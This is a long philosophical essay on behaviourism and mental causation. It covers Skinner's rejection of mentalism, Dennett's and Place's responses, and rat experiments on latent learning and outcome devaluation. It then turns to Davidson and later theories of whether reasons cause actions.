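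The second premise was already becoming outdated when Skinner published it. In 1953, the same year, the Swedish physiologist Bengt Andersson reported that goats started drinking soon after he injected a tiny amount of salt solution into the hypothalamus. In 2015, Yuki Oka and colleagues used light to switch on a group of neurons in mice that had drunk all they wanted, and the mice immediately began drinking again. Switching on a different group made thirsty mice stop drinking. Drugs can also change how hungry or anxious someone is without changing the person's circumstances.

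The mouse experiment changed the middle link without changing the animal's history of deprivation. A behaviourist might reply that an injection or a flash of light also comes from outside. But so does every experimental manipulation, and if that is enough to make it part of the environment, the second premise is trivial. The experiment is good evidence that thirst, in the sense of a drive, causes drinking. It does not settle whether the dry *feeling* does, since the neurons might produce the feeling and the drinking separately.

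Skinner expected such a discovery, but said that people would still control most behaviour through the environment, and he was right. Parents and employers tell people things to influence what they do, and do not intervene directly in the brain. A man about to drink a glass of water will put it down if someone tells him it is poisoned. Skinner would describe the warning as a stimulus that works because of the man's past experience of warnings. On the ordinary view, it works by changing what he believes about the water, and people warn one another because they know that warnings change beliefs.

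### Explaining and explaining away

In *Skinner skinned*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) looked for a better argument behind the ones Skinner gave. At different times, Skinner objected to mental causes for being non-physical, private, internal or merely inferred. But Skinner accepted private and internal events and made inferences himself, so Dennett doubted that any of these was his deepest objection. Dennett thought it was that mental explanations are too easy to give. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a power of putting people to sleep. Explaining someone's clever behaviour by a clever inner man who decides what to do is no better.

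Dennett agreed with Skinner up to this point. When we explain a woman's actions by her beliefs and desires, we assume she will do what makes sense given them. That assumption takes for granted her intelligence, which psychology is supposed to explain. Dennett (1974) had praised the law of effect, the principle that behaviour depends on its past consequences, for avoiding this problem. Like natural selection, it explains how something can come to look purposeful without starting from a purpose.

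Dennett thinks Skinner wrongly assumed that explaining a mental state in non-mental terms shows that the state does not exist. Some explanations do show that a supposed thing does not exist. If the footsteps in the attic turn out to be a loose water pipe, there is no ghost. But explaining water as H₂O did not show that there was no water. Similarly, someone might explain a chess computer's move by saying that it was defending its queen, and an engineer might explain the same move as a long series of simple operations, none of which is about defending anything. The engineer's explanation does not make the first one false. Whenever Skinner gave a history of reinforcement for behaviour that other people explained by beliefs and desires, he concluded that those beliefs and desires, like the ghost, did not exist.

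Dennett also argued that Skinner's explanations could be as empty as the ones Skinner criticised, with the *virtus dormitiva* placed in a person's history instead of in his head. He imagined being robbed at gunpoint for the first time. He hands over his wallet, though nobody has ever reinforced him for doing so. The obvious explanation is that he wants to stay alive and believes the robber will shoot him if he refuses. Skinner would have to say that the situation resembles earlier ones in which similar behaviour paid off. But when people threatened Dennett in the past, apologising may have been what worked. Unless Skinner can say in advance which situations count as similar, he is inventing whatever past the theory needs.

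Skinner had a partial answer in his idea of a rule, which U. T. Place, a British philosopher who defended him, describes in *Conceptual Analysis and the Behaviourist Repudiation of Mentalism* (1999) as a verbal stimulus that specifies a contingency. "Your money or your life" is a rule in this sense. Dennett may never have met a robber, but he has been responding to sentences of this form all his life. However, he would respond differently if he believed that the gun was a toy. To predict what he will do, we need to know whether he believes the robber's sentence, and a Skinnerian would have to find that out from Dennett's history without asking what he believes.

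Dennett defends explanations by belief and desire, but he does not defend inner causes as most people imagine them. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, which does not require each belief to be a separate item in the head. He could be right that Skinner failed to explain beliefs away even if beliefs do not cause behaviour in the way ordinary talk suggests.

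### Place's defence of Skinner's analysis

Place is best known for arguing in the 1950s that consciousness is a process in the brain, but he remained a behaviourist in psychology. In 1987 he answered Dennett in a chapter called "Skinner Re-skinned", and Dennett replied in *Skinner Placed* the same year. In the exchange, they largely agreed about what was wrong with Skinner's reasons for rejecting mentalism. Place thought Skinner's analysis of behaviour could stand without those reasons, because there was a better reason for rejecting mentalism. He thought Dennett's position left no room for that analysis.

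Place's own objection concerned the language of mental explanation. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but it does not follow that he wanted to marry his mother. The words after "wanted to" work rather like a quotation, in which we cannot replace one name with another just because both refer to the same person. Place concluded that when we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, we rely on what the agent has said or might be expected to say. In *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I*, Place (1981) argued that such explanations are therefore viciously circular when used to explain language itself.

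That is a more precise charge of circularity than Skinner's, but it covers much less. In 1999, Place acknowledged that it did not justify rejecting all mental concepts. If a woman has put her plan into words and acts on it, those words belong in the explanation of what she does. We can also use verbs such as "notice", "recognise" and "expect" of creatures that have no language, so Place's objection gives Skinner no reason to object when students say that a pigeon expects food. Place also thought that animals solve problems in ways that involve more than the effects of past consequences, and he attributed the rest to consciousness. T. W. Place (2022), in *Understanding the Types of Language in Behavioural Science*, describes U. T. Place as a critic of mentalism but not an anti-mentalist.

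### A call for peace

Some behaviour analysts now think their field should stop fighting mentalism. In *Suing for Peace in the War Against Mentalism*, Burgos and Killeen (2018) define mentalism as the view that the mind is internal and is a cause. They think three standard objections to it fail: that it implies dualism, that nobody can observe the mind, and that it is impractical.

Burgos and Killeen answer the charge of dualism by arguing that a mind which is inside the body and has effects must be material. Descartes would have denied that the mind has a location, but then he would not count as a mentalist by their definition. Moore, who opposes mentalism, agrees that it can be materialist. Burgos and Killeen also think the line between what is observable and what is not is too unclear to support the attack on mentalism, and they accuse anti-mentalists of equivocating about it. Skinner's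 writings support their criticism. He included toothaches in his science, though only one person can feel each of them, but in a 1987 passage that Moore quotes, he accused cognitive scientists of speculating about processes they could not observe and called their work "premature neurology".

The practical objection has lasted best within the field. *Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin* (2025), from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, explains that behaviour analysts like to do without mental causes because this supports a precise, objective science and effective technology. Psychotherapy provides some evidence on whether it does. Cognitive therapy for depression, a mentalistic technology that gets patients to examine and revise their beliefs, helps many people. In 1996, Neil Jacobson and colleagues compared the full treatment with the part that only encourages patients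 to become more active, and found that this part worked just as well. That result favours Skinner's objection, but the patients who had only become more active also came to think less negatively, about as much as the others did. The trial therefore could not show whether the change in their thinking helped them recover or merely accompanied their recovery.

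## Experiments on whether animals act on what they expect

Skinner took out the pigeon's expectation of food when he rewrote his students' reports. His reason is in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950). In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he complained that anyone who says an animal acts because it expects food now has to explain the expectation instead of the behaviour. The complaint is fair if the expectation never predicts anything that the history of reinforcement doesn't. To test this, experimenters need a situation in which the two lead to different predictions.

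### A maze without food

In 1930, the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group first found food at the end of the run on day 11, so the food could not affect their errors until day 12. On day 12 these rats did as well as those that had found food every day, and they continued to do so, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

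A single meal could hardly have taught the third group of rats the route. The meal followed wrong turns as well as right ones, and the rats that found food from the start had needed many days to improve as much. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to use what they knew until there was food at the end. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

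The experiment shows that rats can learn a maze without food, but not that they can learn without reinforcement of any kind. For example, a rat may find it rewarding to be taken out of the maze at the end of a run. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised them for treating the result as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement. Jensen also thinks they were wrong to say that Skinner believed learning does need it. Another weakness of the experiment is that two of its three groups came from a separate study that Tolman and Honzik published the same year.

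Some psychologists tried to explain latent learning without assuming that the rats had knowledge. Jonson (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested the idea that rats get tired of blind alleys and so gain more experience of the true path. This explanation fits the timing poorly, because if ten days of wandering had already made the rats avoid the blind alleys, their errors should have fallen before day 11, without any food.

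Tolman thought that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. Latent learning doesn't require one, since a rat could learn which turn comes after which without any idea of the overall layout. Tolman's better evidence for maps came from the "sunburst" maze of 1946. He and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by an indirect route, then blocked it and offered an array of new paths. The rats tended to choose the one that led straight to the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis published in 2026, finds that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. There is still good reason to think the rats in the 1930 experiment learned something they did not immediately use, but much less reason to think it was a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that people distort Tolman's famous 1948 article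 on cognitive maps when they read it as a break with behaviourism.

### Making the food worse

Latent learning does not establish what the rats in the maze expected. At Cambridge in 1981, Adams and Dickinson tested more directly whether rats act on what they expect an action to bring. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, they trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the food they had pressed for, and the others ill after they ate the free food. Making the outcome of an action less attractive to the animal in this way is called *outcome devaluation*. When the rats were later allowed to press the lever again, but got no food, they pressed less if they had turned against the food they used to press for than if they had turned against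 the free food.

Both groups had eaten both foods and both had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. No rat had received the food for pressing the lever after coming to dislike it. The experimenters gave no food during the test, so the rats could rely only on what they had already learned. If pressing had produced the food, the rats might have pressed less simply because pressing now had an unpleasant consequence, as Skinner would predict.

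A simple model shows why the result matters. Suppose that a rat's tendency to press has a strength *H*, which changes only when the rat presses:

*H*(new) = *H* + *a*(*r* − *H*)

Here *r* is 1 if food follows the press and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* is the speed of learning. Suppose training has brought *H* up to 1 and *a* is 0.1. The rats don't press while they are learning to dislike the food, so both groups start the test with *H* = 1. After ten presses without food, *H* has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, in both groups. The model predicts that the groups will behave alike, because *H* depends on how reliably pressing was rewarded in the past but not on what the reward was.

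Now suppose instead that the rat's tendency to press depends on

P(food | press) × *V*(food)

where *V* is how good the food is to the rat now. Illness lowers *V*, so rats that dislike the food they worked for should press less from the start of the test. Neither equation is Skinner's, but the first captures the idea that reinforcement simply makes a response more likely, and the second captures the idea that the rat acts on what it expects to get.

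In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla addressed the possibility that an aversion to the food might make the lever, or the whole box, less inviting. They trained each rat to make two responses, each for a different food, and then gave it an aversion to one of the foods. The rat mainly cut back on the response that had earned that food, although it was in the same box with the same appetite. It must have learned which response produced which food.

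### Goals and habits

These experiments led psychologists to define an animal's behaviour as *goal-directed* if it depends on both the animal's knowledge of what the behaviour brings about and the current value of that outcome. The two conditions roughly correspond to belief and desire, but neither requires feelings or language, so the definition could apply to a machine as well as to a rat. Learned behaviour that doesn't meet both conditions is called a *habit*.

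Devaluation changes the second part, the value of the outcome. To test the first, experimenters change how much difference the action makes, which they often measure as

Δ*P* = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If food arrives in 10 per cent of the seconds when a rat presses and never otherwise, Δ*P* is 0.1. If the experimenter starts giving free food in 10 per cent of the other seconds too, Δ*P* drops to zero. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a goal-directed animal should press less.

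An animal's bodily need does not by itself determine how much it values an outcome. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, then made them less hungry before a test with no food. The change had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten those pellets when they were less hungry. They apparently had to learn that the pellets were less good in that state. If hunger were just a drive that pushed the rats to press, reducing it should have reduced pressing straight away.

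With more training, goal-directed behaviour can become a habit that no longer depends on the expected outcome. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 food-rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After he made both groups dislike the food, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as rats with no aversion to it. The simple model with *H* correctly predicts only the second group's behaviour.

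Later experiments show that the amount of training isn't all that matters. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), experimenters gave rats extensive training on two levers that earned different foods. When a press could earn food only every 90 seconds or so, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation. When it could earn food about every 15 seconds, they were not. Pressing declined in both cases once it again produced the food the rats had learned to dislike, so the insensitivity was not simply a failure to acquire the aversion. Dickinson and colleagues found that heavily trained rats did not always press out of habit. In the first two experiments, eating the pellets when less hungry had no effect on such rats' pressing, but it did in a third, which gave them more of this experience.

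### Looking for habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people could form habits in the same way. After three days of training, participants kept pressing a button for a snack even though they had just eaten their fill of it, while those with one day of training pressed less. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that all five of their attempts to produce habits in people through extra training had failed.

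*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which changing Δ*P* also failed to reveal habits. Participants spent three days pressing a key that made a reward more likely. When the researchers changed the rule so that pressing made the reward less likely, these participants cut back just as much as people with less training.

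Three days may be too few to form a habit, or people may have the habit but override it when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in 2019. They had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols and then swapped some of the keys. Well-practised people pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second.

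The tests can also suggest a habit where there is none. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when an experimenter fails to devalue the outcome enough. Someone who has eaten a large bowl of crisps may still like crisps a little, and if she keeps pressing a button for more, it may be because she wants them. This is a problem for any study that treats continued pressing as proof of habit, including those in which the habit seemed to grow with training. It doesn't undermine Adams and Dickinson's original finding, because weak devaluation makes a difference between the groups harder to detect, and they found one.

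If anything, the failures to produce habits in the laboratory count against Skinner's view, because they suggest that even after long practice, people adjust what they do to what they expect to get from it.

### What behaviourists can say

A Skinnerian can point out that the illness is part of the rat's history too, and that the experimenters changed the environment, not the rat's mind, and its behaviour changed as a result. That is true, but the rat has had two separate experiences, one of pressing and getting food and one of eating that food and getting ill. The Skinnerian has to explain why the second should affect pressing, which the rat was not doing at the time. He might suggest that the rat had learned long ago to give up whatever leads to bad food. But a rat raised on laboratory pellets may never have had the chance to learn this, and if the rats had gone on pressing, he could have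 said that their reinforcement had trained them to do so. As with Dennett's robber, the Skinnerian fills in the history after the result is known, so his reply accommodates the devaluation result but does not predict it.

Experiments on the brain make it harder to leave the middle link out of an explanation of behaviour. In 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin and colleagues damaged different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in rats that learned to press levers. Rats with damage to one part stayed sensitive to devaluation even after training that made pressing a habit in intact rats. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part were insensitive to devaluation under conditions in which intact rats pressed less. Animals with the same history of pressing, feeding and devaluation thus behaved differently because of a difference inside them, so we can't predict what a rat will do from that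 history alone. The results don't show that a rat consciously expects anything.

Another reply appeals to *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that regularly accompanies food, such as the click of the dispenser, becomes a reinforcer itself. Perhaps the click became less reinforcing when the food was devalued, so the rats had less reinforcement for pressing. This reply predicts that devaluing a food weakens its signals as reinforcers, which seems to be false. John Parkinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that rats would still learn a new response to produce a signal for food after the food had been devalued. A test without food can also omit the click, and then neither group has anything to reinforce its pressing.

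Clark Hull, a behaviourist of Tolman's generation, had a theory that does better, because it can predict the devaluation result. He thought that an animal on its way to food makes small anticipatory versions of its eating movements, which produce internal stimuli that help to guide it. If the food has made the rat ill, the anticipatory response might be one of disgust, and the rat would press less. With two responses and two foods, each food would need its own anticipatory response. The theory therefore works only if the rat has an inner stand-in for the outcome, which is much of what Tolman meant by an expectation.

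Unlike Skinner, the psychologist Howard Rachlin wanted science to keep mental words, but he thought they named patterns of outward behaviour over time. He called this approach *teleological behaviourism*. "Overt behavior does not just reveal the mind; it *is* the mind," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Place of Ordinary Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis* (Lazzeri, 2017). On this view, an animal's hunger is its whole pattern of seeking food and avoiding delays in getting it. The pattern explains each part as its *final cause*, the larger whole into which the part fits. For example, a pianist plays a certain phrase because she is playing a concerto, and this explanation does not require an inner event that makes her play it.

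Rachlin could therefore agree that Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed because they wanted the food. Wanting it would consist in pressing for it while it was good, refusing it once it had made them ill, and pressing less for it afterwards. This describes the result sensibly but doesn't predict it. Adams trained one group of rats with 100 rewarded presses and another with 500. Before the test, rats in both groups had pressed the lever for food and later refused to eat it. Rachlin couldn't predict from the idea of a pattern that only one group would press less. He would have to learn this from the test, and then count the two groups as showing different patterns.

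Lazzeri, who is sympathetic to Rachlin, objects that some mental events happen at a particular moment. Someone multiplying in her head is doing it now, even if she shows no sign of it. The rats raise a similar difficulty. After the illness but before the test, a rat that will press less already differs from one that will carry on pressing, though both may be sitting quietly in their cages. Rachlin can say that the difference consists in what each rat would do if it had the lever. But it is reasonable to ask what about the rats now makes this true, and Yin's experiments suggest that part of the answer is in their brains.

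## Whether reasons are causes of actions

The rat experiments are evidence that behaviour depends on something inside the animal as well as on its history. In the 1950s, many British and American philosophers would have thought this had no bearing on whether a person's *reasons* cause her actions. They were not behaviourists of Skinner's kind, and they agreed that a thirsty woman crosses the room because she wants a drink and believes there is water in the jug, but they denied that this explanation names a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the usual view then, this explains Gilbert's kneeling without citing his decision as a cause. Donald Davidson did most to overturn that view, in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

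### Explaining without causes

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle treated motives as dispositions. A brittle glass is one that would shatter if something hit it. If we say that a glass broke because it was brittle, we are not describing a second event besides the blow. If we say that a man boasted to a stranger out of vanity, we mean that his boasting fits a pattern. Whenever he sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them.

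Critics objected that a man might boast out of vanity only once. Davidson thought they might be right, but he pointed out that Ryle's pattern still includes a desire (for admiration) and a belief (that boasting will win it). A disposition can also be a cause without being an event. We say that a plate broke because it had a crack, although the crack had been there for years. In such cases some event usually triggers the effect, and in the boasting case it could be the man's noticing the stranger.

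In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe gave an account of intentional action that doesn't mention causes. She asked what kind of question a reason answers. Her example is a man who is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house, and asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and shows how one part of it serves another. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if this sense of "Why?" applies to it. If the man said he hadn't realised he was pumping water, the question would not apply, and he would not be pumping water intentionally.

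The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ryle and Anscombe did not clearly hold all the views that Davidson attacked. The American philosopher A. I. Melden did hold them. In *Free Action* (1961), he discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn the driver's motive, we find out that he was signalling. Melden thought that this gives us a fuller description of what the driver did, and that causes have nothing to do with it.

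### The logical connection argument

Melden also argued that a desire to perform an action could not be a cause of that action. His argument, applied to the driver, is as follows.

1. A cause and its effect are distinct things.
2. If two things are distinct, it is possible to say what each of them is without mentioning the other.
3. Nobody can say what a desire to signal is without mentioning signalling.
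4. So a desire to signal cannot cause signalling.

The first premise comes from Hume. Melden defended the third by supposing that a desire is an inner event, such as a feeling of tension. A desire has to be a desire for something. But we could describe the tension completely without mentioning food or signalling, so nothing about it would make it a desire for food rather than a desire to signal.

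The second premise is the weak one. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, finds that Melden and others mistakenly took Hume's requirement that cause and effect be distinct to imply a requirement on how people describe them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so nobody can say what sunburn is without mentioning the sun, but the sun and the burn are still two different things. Davidson showed that we can describe any cause in this way. If a frayed cable caused a fire, we can call the cable "the cause of the fire", and it is true by definition that the cause of the fire caused the fire. The way we describe two things can make a sentence about them true by definition, but it doesn't affect whether one caused the other. Annette Baier had made a similar criticism of Melden in 1962.

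The connection between wanting to do something and doing it is also looser than the argument suggests. A man can want to turn on the light and not do it, or turn it on without wanting to. Even when he does what he wants, his desire was not for that particular action, since he could have satisfied it by flipping the switch at a different moment or in a different way.

Davidson contrasted desires with solubility. Saying that a tablet dissolved in water because it was water-soluble is not very informative, since dissolving in water is the only test of being water-soluble. A desire, however, is also evident in feelings and in actions other than the one it explains, so citing it adds new information. Meehl similarly thought that calling food a reinforcer was informative.

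Another objection to treating reasons as causes was that causes require laws, and no laws seem to connect reasons with actions. Hume had said that one event causes another only if events like the first are followed by events like the second. But when we say that someone did something because of a threat, we don't imply that he would do the same if threatened again. Davidson agreed that no exact laws connect threats, desires or beliefs with actions, but he denied that the laws had to use those terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Any law that covers the case would describe the storm in other terms. Similarly, a law that covers a reason and an action might describe them as events in the nervous system. Davidson later developed this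 idea into a theory of mind and brain called anomalous monism.

### Having a reason and acting for it

These replies show at most that reasons *could* be causes. Davidson's argument that they *are* causes starts from his account of what a reason is. When someone does something for a reason, he argued, she has

(a) a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and

(b) a belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind.

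He called this pair the *primary reason* for the action. The attitude can be a desire, a moral principle or a passing whim, and the person need not think it worth acting on. A man might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it a good idea.

But someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. Suppose a letter addressed to the thirsty woman's husband is lying next to the jug. She wants a drink and believes that walking to the table will get her one. She also wants to read the letter and believes that walking to the table will let her do so. Both pairs of desire and belief meet Davidson's two conditions, but she walks to the table only to get the water.

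Melden would explain this by saying that her reason places her walk in a larger pattern, but the walk fits both patterns equally well. Both reasons count in favor of walking to the table, and her legs move in the same way whichever one she acts on. Davidson answered that her thirst and her belief about the jug caused her to walk, while her curiosity and her belief about the letter did not. Whether she was prying depends on which pair she acted on, so anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other difference between the two. Philosophers call this demand *Davidson's challenge*, and it is still the best argument for his view.

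In the simplest version of the story, the woman would have stayed in her chair if she had not been thirsty, and would have gone to the table even if she had not been curious. But suppose she was curious enough that she would have gone even if she had not been thirsty. Then her walk did not depend on her thirst, just as the smashing of the bottle did not depend on Suzy's throw when Billy's rock was right behind hers. Her reason for going was still the water. To apply Davidson's answer here, we have to say that her thirst *produced* the walk, through a process that ran to her legs from her thirst and not from her curiosity.

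Some philosophers thought that people know their own reasons without evidence, which is not how they know about causes. Davidson replied, and Skinner would have agreed, that we can be wrong about our reasons. A man who is poisoning Charles may want to spare him pain but also want him out of the way, and he could be mistaken about which motive is making him do it. This kind of mistake is easy to understand if the question is which motive caused the poisoning. Even when the man is right and has no evidence, what he knows may still be a causal fact.

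### The climber

On the *causal theory of action*, which grew out of Davidson's paper, an event is an intentional action if and only if mental states that make sense of it cause it in the right way. In many later versions, the desire and the belief cause an intention, which then causes the body to move. The philosopher David Velleman called this "the standard story of action". On this account, the tickled sleeper does not count as raising his arm, because no intention of his caused the movement.

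The difficulty lies in the words "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. His desire and belief would make sense of letting go, and they cause his hands to open, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

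In another case, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, the causal chain goes wrong outside the body. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired on purpose, and his firing killed his enemy, but few people would say he killed him on purpose.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed that a result such as the victim's death is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned. This rules out the gunman's case, since he planned to shoot his victim, not to have pigs trample him. It does not help with the climber, who had no plan. Requiring that the climber's desire and belief first cause a further desire to loosen his grip does not help either, since that further desire might be what unnerves him. Davidson despaired of saying exactly how reasons must cause an action for it to be intentional.

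Others have been more hopeful. Mele suggested that an intention must be the *proximate* cause of the movement, with nothing in between. This rules out the climber's case, where an attack of nerves comes between the two. But nerve signals always come between an intention and a movement, so Mele has to explain why trembling stops the movement from being an action when these signals don't.

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have looked instead at how closely a movement follows what the agent is trying to do. If the rope had been stickier, a man who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hands wider. If he had noticed that a safety latch still held the rope to his hips, he would have undone it. The unnerved climber would have done neither. Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to focus on what happens before an action. In his view, the agent has to be guiding the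 movement while it is going on.

I think this is the right approach, and it fits the devaluation experiments, in which rats adjusted their actions to what those actions would bring them. But the condition has counterexamples too. Suppose a man's nerves no longer reach his arm, and a neuroscientist who can detect what he is trying to do moves it for him, following every change of mind. His arm moves exactly as he is trying to move it, but it is not clear whether he or the neuroscientist is raising it.

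Other proposals draw on research into attention and the control of movement. None has won general acceptance, though some philosophers argue that rival theories face similar difficulties. If no solution exists, nobody can define action in terms of mental causes, but reasons could still cause actions. People can know that a rock broke a window without being able to say which blows break which windows. Davidson gave up on the definition but continued to believe that reasons cause actions.

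### Where is the agent?

Melden had also complained that if desires caused our movements, we would be the helpless victims of what goes on inside us. Davidson asked, "Why on earth should a cause turn an action into a mere happening?" He thought the worry came from assuming that every cause needs someone to bring it about. The woman's thirst can make her walk without anyone making it have that effect. If she had to do this herself, we could ask what caused her to do it, and then what caused that cause, without end.

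In 1992 Velleman revived the complaint that the standard story of action leaves out the agent. In that story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. The person seems to be only the place where this happens. Velleman thought the story was accurate for people who are somehow cut off from what they do, such as an addict who injects heroin although she knows she would do better to resist, or someone who says afterwards that it was her resentment speaking, not her. For full-blooded action, he thought, something in the mind had to play the agent's role. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever motives seem to the person to be the better reasons.

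The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby thinks Velleman is wrong to look inside a person for something to play the agent's role. In *Agency and Alienation*, she argues that the agent is the human being, and that nothing inside a human being could take over that role. If the standard story leaves the agent out, it also leaves her out when she is depressed or addicted, so it can't be adequate for those cases alone. Hornsby also denies that people need an extra motive in order to act fully. A woman who puts on her coat, buys an evening paper and catches the bus home is not expressing her deepest values, but her actions aren't defective.

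Hornsby traces the trouble to the habit of looking for actions inside the head. Hume concluded from anatomy that we can only set "animal spirits" moving in the nerves, and that these eventually move our limbs. Hornsby imagines Jane, who learns everything about nerve signals from an account that never mentions the organism they occur in. Jane would understand how an arm comes to move without finding anyone who moves it.

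Hornsby proposes instead that a woman raises her arm on purpose if she tries to raise it and thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, and it goes up because she tries. When a neuroscientist moves the arm, he pre-empts this capacity. Hornsby admits that her account is circular, since it explains raising an arm by a capacity to raise an arm, so it could not satisfy anyone who wants a definition. But the account is still causal. Hornsby agrees that a person's reasons causally explain what she does, and objects only to treating them as items inside her that move her limbs.

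A defender of the standard story can reply that it does include the agent. When a woman digests her lunch, her stomach breaks down the food, and nobody objects that a physiologist's account of this leaves her out. Likewise, her walking to the table might consist in her desires, beliefs and intentions causing her body to move. Hornsby would say that digesting goes on in her, while walking is something she does. That is true, but the standard story was an attempt to explain this difference.

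### Theories that do without inner causes

Roderick Chisholm's 1964 theory of *agent causation* restores the agent's role by making her the cause of her action. Her causing it does not consist in an event or state inside her causing something. In *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman defend a different version. They agree that saying an agent causes an event is not shorthand for saying one event causes another, but they deny that agents cause their own actions, or that actions are events at all. Erasmus Mayr treats human action as one example of a kind of causation common in nature, in which the cause is a thing rather than an event.

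These theories give the agent a role in causing the action, but they do not answer Davidson's challenge. The woman causes her crossing whether she goes for the water or for the letter, so something else has to determine which reason she acts on. Citing her as the cause also does not seem to explain why she gets up when she does, since she was there all along.

*Teleological* theories explain an action by its goal. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that "the woman crossed the room in order to drink" is a complete explanation, and that "in order to" doesn't have to be translated into talk about causes. Guido Löhrer and Sehon answer Davidson's challenge with counterfactuals. Suppose Mary is eating asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it were bland, but not if it were unhealthy, then she is eating it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon think these counterfactuals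 are true because of her action's purposes, not because of mental states that cause it.

This works in simple cases but has the same problem as in the letter example. Perhaps Mary is eating the asparagus for her health, but would have eaten it for its taste if it had been unhealthy. Then the first counterfactual is false, although health is her reason. Löhrer and Sehon could point to other counterfactuals, such as what she would do if someone offered her a healthier vegetable that tasted worse. But unlike Davidson, they could not appeal to a process that actually produced her eating.

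Anscombe's followers say that an agent's own knowledge of what she is doing makes her action intentional. Suppose a man in a supermarket picks up margarine although his shopping list says butter. The mistake is in what he does, not in the list. If a detective recording what the man takes wrote "butter", the mistake would be in the detective's list. An agent's *practical knowledge* is like the shopping list because it sets the standard that the action has to meet. Anscombe took from Aquinas the idea that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Many readers think she meant a *formal* cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, as a statue's shape makes the bronze a statue. Readers disagree about whether she also thought that practical knowledge makes things happen.

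On the formal reading, the woman is going for the water because that is how she understands what she is doing. But the poisoner may sincerely think he is acting out of mercy when his real reason is to get Charles out of the way. If he can be wrong about this, his own account of his reason does not make it his reason. Carl Ginet, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists with Sehon among those who think psychological explanation can do without mental causes, appealed to intentions. On his view, the woman acts on her thirst if, as she walks, she intends her walk to satisfy it. That seems right but incomplete, since one could still ask whether this intention had anything to do with her walking.

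### If Skinner were right

If Skinner was right in 1967 that the woman's thirst and belief have no part in causing her to walk, then the causal theory implies that she does not act when she crosses the room, and that nobody ever acts. Walking across and travelling on a stretcher would still have different causes, but her reasons would not be among them. A causal theorist might save the theory by counting a history of reinforcement as the right sort of cause. But that would be Skinner's theory of purpose, and it would no longer explain her walk by what she saw in walking.

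Agent-causal theories would be weakened about as much, because Skinner gives the environment the role they give the agent. Hornsby's account requires that people's arms go up because they try to raise them, so it would fail too if that were false.

If beliefs have no effect on action, a teleological theorist could still say that the woman crosses the room in order to drink, since this is not a claim about inner causes. But Löhrer and Sehon's answer to Davidson would face a problem, because changing only Mary's belief that asparagus is healthy would not stop her eating it. They would need counterfactuals about her circumstances and her past instead. Skinner had already explained the letter-poster's walk in that way, by whom he had met on it before. This is a causal answer to Davidson's challenge, with the cause in the man's history. Davidson's challenge is therefore a reason to think that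 acting for a reason involves causes, but it does not show that those causes are inner states. The case for inner states has to come from elsewhere, such as the devaluation experiments.

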